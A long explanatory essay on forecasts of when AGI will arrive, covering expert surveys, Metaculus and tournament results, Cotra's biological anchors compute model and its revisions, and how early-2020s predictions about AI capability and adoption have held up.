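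|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 10% by 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | HLMI | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 10% by 2029 |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 | 10% by 2050 |
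| Metaculus, weaker question | October 2022 | Four tests, none of them physical | 2028 | Had been 2042 in about spring 2022 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2022 | Four harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2040 | Had been 2057 in about spring 2022 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% person with expert help | 2043 | 31% by 2030, 81% by 2100 |
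| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from the definitions. On the same day in 2022, Metaculus users' forecast dates for the weaker and stronger versions of AGI were twelve years apart. Samotsvety gave its version a 31% chance by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029. Both estimates could be reasonable, because a machine that can match a well-advised expert in conversation may still be unable to wire a house, which HLMI would have to do more cheaply than an electrician.

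## Why did the biological anchors model put AGI in the 2050s?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when AGI would arrive, rather than collect people's judgements as surveys and forecasting sites do. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a powerful enough AI, forecast how much developers could afford each year, and looked for the year when they could afford enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says her method treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found her forecast the most informative on the subject.

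In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast "transformative AI", which is not quite the same as AGI. She used the term for AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. At that rate the economy would double in under three years. She thought an AI could do this by taking over a wide range of jobs or by greatly speeding up research into other powerful technologies.

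The model's result is a capability forecast, because the calculation only gives the year when someone could afford to train a system that meets that definition. The definition makes it sound like an adoption forecast, since growth can't speed up tenfold unless people use the AI.

### How much computation would it take?

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.

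She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run. Training it would take far more, because a model learns from a huge number of examples. With her central values, the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of its experience. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of examples needed. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well.

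Cotra used the formula to estimate the cost of training a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that the model would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second. It would take an hour of play to tell how well the model was learning, so H is 3,600. Training would require about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained one.

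Cotra estimated that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She was most uncertain about the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether one model performs better than another. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked immediately. But a transformative model might need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so comparing two models on it might take months or years of experience. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

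She added three other estimates, based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. The table gives all six, with the probability she assigned to each.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain running for 32 years, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
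| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any given time, each with a nervous system like a nematode's that performs 10,000 FLOP per second. She multiplied their combined FLOP per second by the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

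She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that a company could already have trained a transformative model for a modest sum, and none had. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text but was still much less useful than a person for almost any job. The genome anchor had a similar problem. If it were right, the model that learns video games would have cost only about $2 million, so somebody should already have built one.

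Cotra thought the medium horizon was most likely. Trainers could shorten a horizon of months to hours or days by rewarding behaviour they expected to produce good results later, or by breaking long tasks into short steps. If even the evolution anchor was too low, she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century.

These weights put the midpoint close to the medium-horizon estimate, between eleven and twelve powers of ten above GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the date.

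### When could someone afford it?

Cotra then forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her inputs. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and that cost to double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

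The three forecasts multiply together to give effective compute, meaning the computation used in training times the gain from better algorithms. In 2019 a training run of 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million. By 2040 the largest run would cost about $180 billion, or 180,000 times as much. If Cotra's other rates apply from 2020, each dollar would buy about 250 times as much computation, and algorithms would be 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. The largest run would then be equivalent to between 2 × 10³² and 5 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is enough for the short-horizon anchor but not the medium one.

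Cotra's model did this for every year and every level of computation that might be needed. It gave an 8% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance passed 50% in about 2053, and Cotra's own overall median was 2050.

The date depended heavily on the growth forecasts. Hadshar replaced Cotra's with those of about thirty superforecasters from a 2022 tournament, and the median moved to about 2090. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but their forecasts also implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, which made the most difference. The comparison is rough because the tournament's questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. The superforecasters also seem not to have accepted the model. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when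 they were asked directly, their median answer was under 4%. They gave AGI a 13% chance by the same year, so they seem to have thought that it could arrive without causing explosive economic growth.

### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she had become more hopeful that training with short horizons would be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so some of the ten-year change came from an easier target.

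She also revised her hardware figures. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used as a reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these changes made computation roughly ten times cheaper than she had thought. Under her growth forecasts, that brought AGI only about two years closer.

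Cotra's 2020 model left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added it in 2023. His model divides research and the rest of the economy into tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. In his model, doubling the effort put into software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient, so when AI does some of the research, algorithms improve and AI can then do more of it. Davidson also assumes that investors spend much more once they see what AI can do.

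The feedback has little effect at first but shortens the last stretch considerably. Alexander reported in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Alexander also reported that the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 2040 for the model with Davidson's settings.

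### Effective compute grew much faster than expected

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI, and Alexander also applied the comparison to Cotra's model. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by the expected 30%.

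In a simplified example, the assumed growth rate moves the forecast by a decade. If AGI needs a trillion (10^12) times more effective compute than GPT-3, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes 12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years from 2020, which gives 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 12 / 1.029, or about 12 years, which gives 2032.

The first answer is about ten years earlier than the date from Cotra's model. One reason may be that 3.6-fold growth a year is faster than she and Davidson expected. Crox's figure for Davidson's model is about 2.5, and Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050. The table shows when effective compute would reach the median estimate for each anchor, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

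| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The real model has a wide range of possible requirements around each median and includes a 10% chance that no anchor is high enough. Its growth rate also changes over time, because spending rises very quickly before 2025 and more slowly after 2040, and because the model limits how far prices can fall and algorithms can improve.

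The choice between 2.5 and 3.6 also affects how much of the shortfall came from the algorithm forecast. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices and were mainly wrong about algorithms. With his figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten. But Crox's figures imply that Cotra and Davidson expected computation itself to grow only about 1.9-fold a year, when it actually grew at least 4-fold, so algorithms account for only a little over half. Part of the rest came from companies making their training runs longer, which neither model had included.

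Alexander quotes Cotra's warning about her forecast for algorithms: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months and efficiency had improved by 68% a year.

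Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. This was sensible, but it made her forecast less accurate. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without the adjustment, she would have forecast far too little algorithmic progress, since a threefold improvement each year means a halving time of less than eight months.

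The figure of 200% is itself uncertain. Epoch AI has limited data, and finds it hard to separate better algorithms from better training data.

### How the criticisms have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site Less Wrong and writes about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. According to Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people kept making estimates based on biology, that these never worked, and that somebody would publish another one putting AGI thirty years away when the world was two years from ending. He expected researchers to find, well before the 2050s, a new kind of method that would make the calculation irrelevant.

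Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. The new method Yudkowsky expected has not yet appeared. Alexander sees only one real break in the trends since 2020, which came in 2024 when developers began to give models more computation to work through each answer, and he considers it too small to count. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s if either the existing methods succeeded early or somebody found better ones. That reasoning now looks good, because the existing methods have improved much faster than Cotra expected.

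His joke about thirty years has some support in the older record. The AI Futures Project notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also started from the brain's computing power, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The four predictions put AGI between 22 and 41 years away. The group still considers the method's record surprisingly good. That seems generous to Moravec, though Kurzweil and Legg could still prove right.

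The blogger Nostalgebraist argues that the model is little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford even a simulation of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. So far, Moore's law has mattered less than spending and algorithms.

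Nostalgebraist's broader point has held up much better. He argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave the forecast for algorithms as an example. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the computation needed and relatively little on the growth forecasts. The largest known error was in the input she had studied least.

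Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He also expected algorithms to improve faster, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. Both criticisms look right. If growth could plausibly be between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold a year, closing the gap of twelve powers of ten could take 12 to 30 years. Cotra published aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast, and a spreadsheet that readers could adjust. But a best guess that included this uncertainty would probably have put the chance of AGI by 2030 above 8%.

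### Does a corrected date near 2030 vindicate the method?

Alexander is impressed that the model gives a date of about 2030 once its growth rates are corrected. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would give a date close to that. In the simplified example, this correction raises growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year and closes the gap in 13 years.

When Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 by also cutting the effective compute needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This second change replaced the requirement based on biology with one based on what existing AI could do.

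A date near 2030 also matches what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't make it right. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and we can't work it out from the growth figures. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested much. At 10.7-fold growth, developers would have reached its median in about 2025, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. This counts against that anchor, although slow adoption could explain some of the delay.

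Alexander thinks experience has ruled out short horizons too, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. He seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is how long it takes to judge a model's performance in training, with the length of the tasks the model can do afterwards. Cotra thought that skills learned over short periods might carry over to longer tasks.

If growth stayed at 10.7-fold, effective compute would reach every anchor in the table by 2037, so the unknown requirement might not matter much. But Crox expects spending to slow by around 2030, when the data centres for a new model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth fell to 2.5-fold after 2030, effective compute would reach the long-horizon estimate in about 2042 and the evolution estimate in about 2049.

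Cotra correctly assumed that AI would keep improving as effective compute grew. Her use of biology to estimate how much compute AGI needs remains untested, and some of her successors have stopped using it. The AI Futures Project still tracks effective compute, but it uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much AGI needs, because it considers this better evidence than the brain.

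Karnofsky argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for setting rough limits on the date. But relying on the 2020 model for a lower limit would have been risky, because someone who ignored every date with less than a 10% chance would have ruled out 2030.

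## How have the AI forecasts of the early 2020s held up?

It is too early to score forecasts such as the one from AI researchers surveyed in 2022, who gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2059 or 2060. Under Mullins's 30% rule, that forecast would be right if HLMI arrived between 2049 and 2071. It can't be confirmed before 2049, although an earlier arrival would make it wrong. For now, we can check how accurately the same people forecast nearer events, such as AI's scores on particular tests, and how far they have since moved their dates.

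### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on one of the threats. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, to learn whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

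Four of these concerned AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
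| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the chances of a result at least that good, or at least that early. A well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, so both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But better language models improved all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

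Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The amount captured depends on who will pay for the machines, so the error in the carbon capture forecasts looks like the overestimates of adoption in older forecasts.

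In all of these examples, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which may be why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. So the experts' better result on AI is only weak evidence that they understood it better.

Individual participants easily beat an educated sample of the public but did not beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a participant in the middle of the group and one ahead of five in six. There was weak evidence that the median beat "nothing changes", but no evidence that it beat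 "the trend continues".

The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far and the risks they forecast for 2100, so the most accurate participants don't favour either side of the argument over those risks. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

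### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 asked about 32 milestones as well as HLMI. Alexander graded both sets of forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table gives the years by which respondents thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching some of these milestones.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
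| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

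The last entry is newer than Alexander's grading. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. The 2016 panel's forecast for this milestone was forty years too late and the 2022 panel's was eleven years too late, and both would fail under the 30% rule.

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 panel. He counts six milestones that AI reached earlier than expected and six that it reached late or had missed, which suggests no bias toward early or late dates. That result depends on some close calls. His table seems to contain seven or eight late milestones, not six. He also counts two of the early ones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached when grading the 2016 survey but not when grading the 2022 survey. Without those two, the count is four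 early and seven or eight late, which makes the 2016 panel look somewhat too optimistic.

The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the panel expected and none later. AI had already reached three of the nine, including the poker result, when the panel answered. ChatGPT achieved another five about three months after the survey, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which the panel expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

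Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever delay sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of the year they are asked. If a task always seems six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI then masters the task in 2023, the first group will look accurate. The survey results partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always given the same delay.

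### Only early events can be marked early on

The 2022 panel's bad result was partly inevitable. Its earliest date for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the survey in 2023.

Grading forecasts before their dates can make a forecaster look too cautious, because any predicted events that have already happened came early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster lists 100 inventions and gives each a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within ten. After two years, about ten will have arrived, all well before their median dates. Someone who looks only at those ten will conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious. The right comparison is between the number of inventions that have arrived and the number the forecaster expected by then.

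The 2022 panel still fails that comparison. AI reached eight of the 32 milestones before the year by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance of doing so. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, this would have happened with about three milestones at most. As in the tournament, one advance in language models accounts for several of the eight.

Counting unresolved questions as well as resolved ones can reverse the verdict on Metaculus's AI forecasts. By 2021, seven of 41 questions asking for a date had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, which makes the forecasters look too cautious. But they had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Their probabilities implied that about six or more of those eleven would resolve, and only four did.

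On the site's other early AI questions, forecasters also seem to have expected slightly too much. They expected about 17 of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a deadline to come true, and 11 did. On 16 questions asking for a number, progress was faster than expected in eight cases and slower in eight. Forecasters were overconfident on these questions, as only two answers fell within the range that should have contained half of them. Most of the yes-or-no questions ran for only a few months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for decades ahead.

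Alexander also reports a later comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points over all the questions, but by 0.88 points on those about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or people may have asked harder questions about it.

Bold public predictions with short deadlines produce the opposite bias, because they can quickly be proved wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of these by September 2026 and found one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its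 20% hit rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it does show that some have overestimated AI.

### Dates that moved in both directions

Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have moved their dates for AGI closer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found this in all five groups it examined, from company leaders to superforecasters. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the original dates were too late, because forecasters who had used all the evidence could not have predicted the direction of their next revision.

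The movement on Metaculus was less steady. The date for its weaker version of AGI fell from 2028 in October 2022 to January 2026, as The Decoder reported. It then slipped. January 2026 passed without a system that met all four tests, which is not much of a failure for a date with a 50% chance. The tests are also odd enough that the answer may depend partly on whether anyone bothers to run them. In Anthony's question (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the estimate stood at October 2027 in late October 2025, and it moved again in 2026:

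| When | Weaker AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row gives the most recent Metaculus forecasts on record, which were made before the Riemann proof of November 2026. Forecasters were still very unsure, with the middle half of the distribution for stronger AGI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

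The stronger date was July 2031 at the start of 2025. It moved more than two years later during that year, then moved closer in 2026. 80,000 Hours attributes the delay to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had trained them on maths and code, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Much of the improvement also came from giving the models more time to think, which was too expensive to keep multiplying. New coding models reversed the mood in February 2026. The same article warns that opinion probably overshot both times, which seems right, because a few months of news can reveal little about a date years away.

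### The expert panel's 2026 timelines

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. It surveys several hundred experts from industry, universities and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

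In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, if we draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065. That is the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, and 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, so anyone who expects long arguments over definitions should give a later date than for AGI itself.

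The panel's short-range forecasts from the same survey already look low. The research group METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so most of the expected increase had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

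### *AI 2027*

Some forecasts from people who expect AGI soon have proved too fast. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors' median forecast was that AI would surpass human programmers about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

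In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors estimate that the things they had put numbers on moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. The individual results varied a good deal:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
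| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on METR's measure was 66% as fast as the authors' published curve predicted, but they later found an error in that curve. Progress was 104% as fast as a corrected curve predicted. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would give 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. They deserve some credit for choosing the less flattering figure, though they were grading their own predictions.

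If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, its events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A delay of about two years doesn't refute the scenario. But all the graded predictions were for less than a year ahead, and nobody can yet check the scenario's most dramatic claims, which are about what happens after AI automates research.

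Other forecasters at the start of 2025 predicted AI's test scores fairly accurately. 80,000 Hours describes a survey of people who were mostly optimistic about AI, in which the errors on these measures roughly cancelled out. They greatly underestimated revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the figure reached $30 billion. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. Results like these may therefore be an indirect test of people's views on AGI, although someone can expect high scores and still think that they have little to do with AGI.

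### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The expert panel forecast when AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, though a quarter of the experts gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60% by 2040.

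On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute subject expertise. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

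Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved as early as 2026. Häggström notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but still well after 2026.

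The panel's forecast is a fairer test than the Riemann dates because the institute chose the question before anyone knew the answer. The panel underestimated AI at mathematics, as forecasters did in the tournament and on the theorem milestone, though a single result doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Computers can often check answers in mathematics, so developers can train models on them.

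Forecasters may now overcorrect. P versus NP is another of the seven problems, and within about a week of the proof, a betting market's odds that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people in the industry believe AGI arrived in 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If they are right, most of the AGI dates forecast in 2022 were far too late.

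The results give this view some support. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds that come without instructions, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. People who hold this view can fairly argue that a system able to do both is general in a way that no earlier program was.

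However, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard set-up. The test's makers warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The model also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is not evidence about this model, because it came from a different, stronger one.

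Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) argues that AGI has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing about it if it had. That is unconvincing, since much of the dispute is about definitions. The article's better evidence is an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

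Old forecasts should be scored by the definition the forecasters used. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, so a model that fails more than a quarter of a set of ordinary computer tasks has not reached it, and the researchers' forecast of 2060 remains unresolved.

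## Has the use of AI kept pace with what it can do?

Since 2022, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected, but how quickly people have put it to use varies a great deal between fields. The target dates have now passed for two sets of predictions from the 2010s, about radiologists and self-driving cars. In both cases, the forecasts of capability were more accurate than the forecasts of adoption.

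### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, which meant by 2021, though he added, "It might be 10 years", which would extend the deadline to 2026.

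The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was that AI would take over the diagnosis of scans, a subject Hinton knew well. The advice also depended on how hospitals, regulators and insurers would behave, which he knew much less about. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

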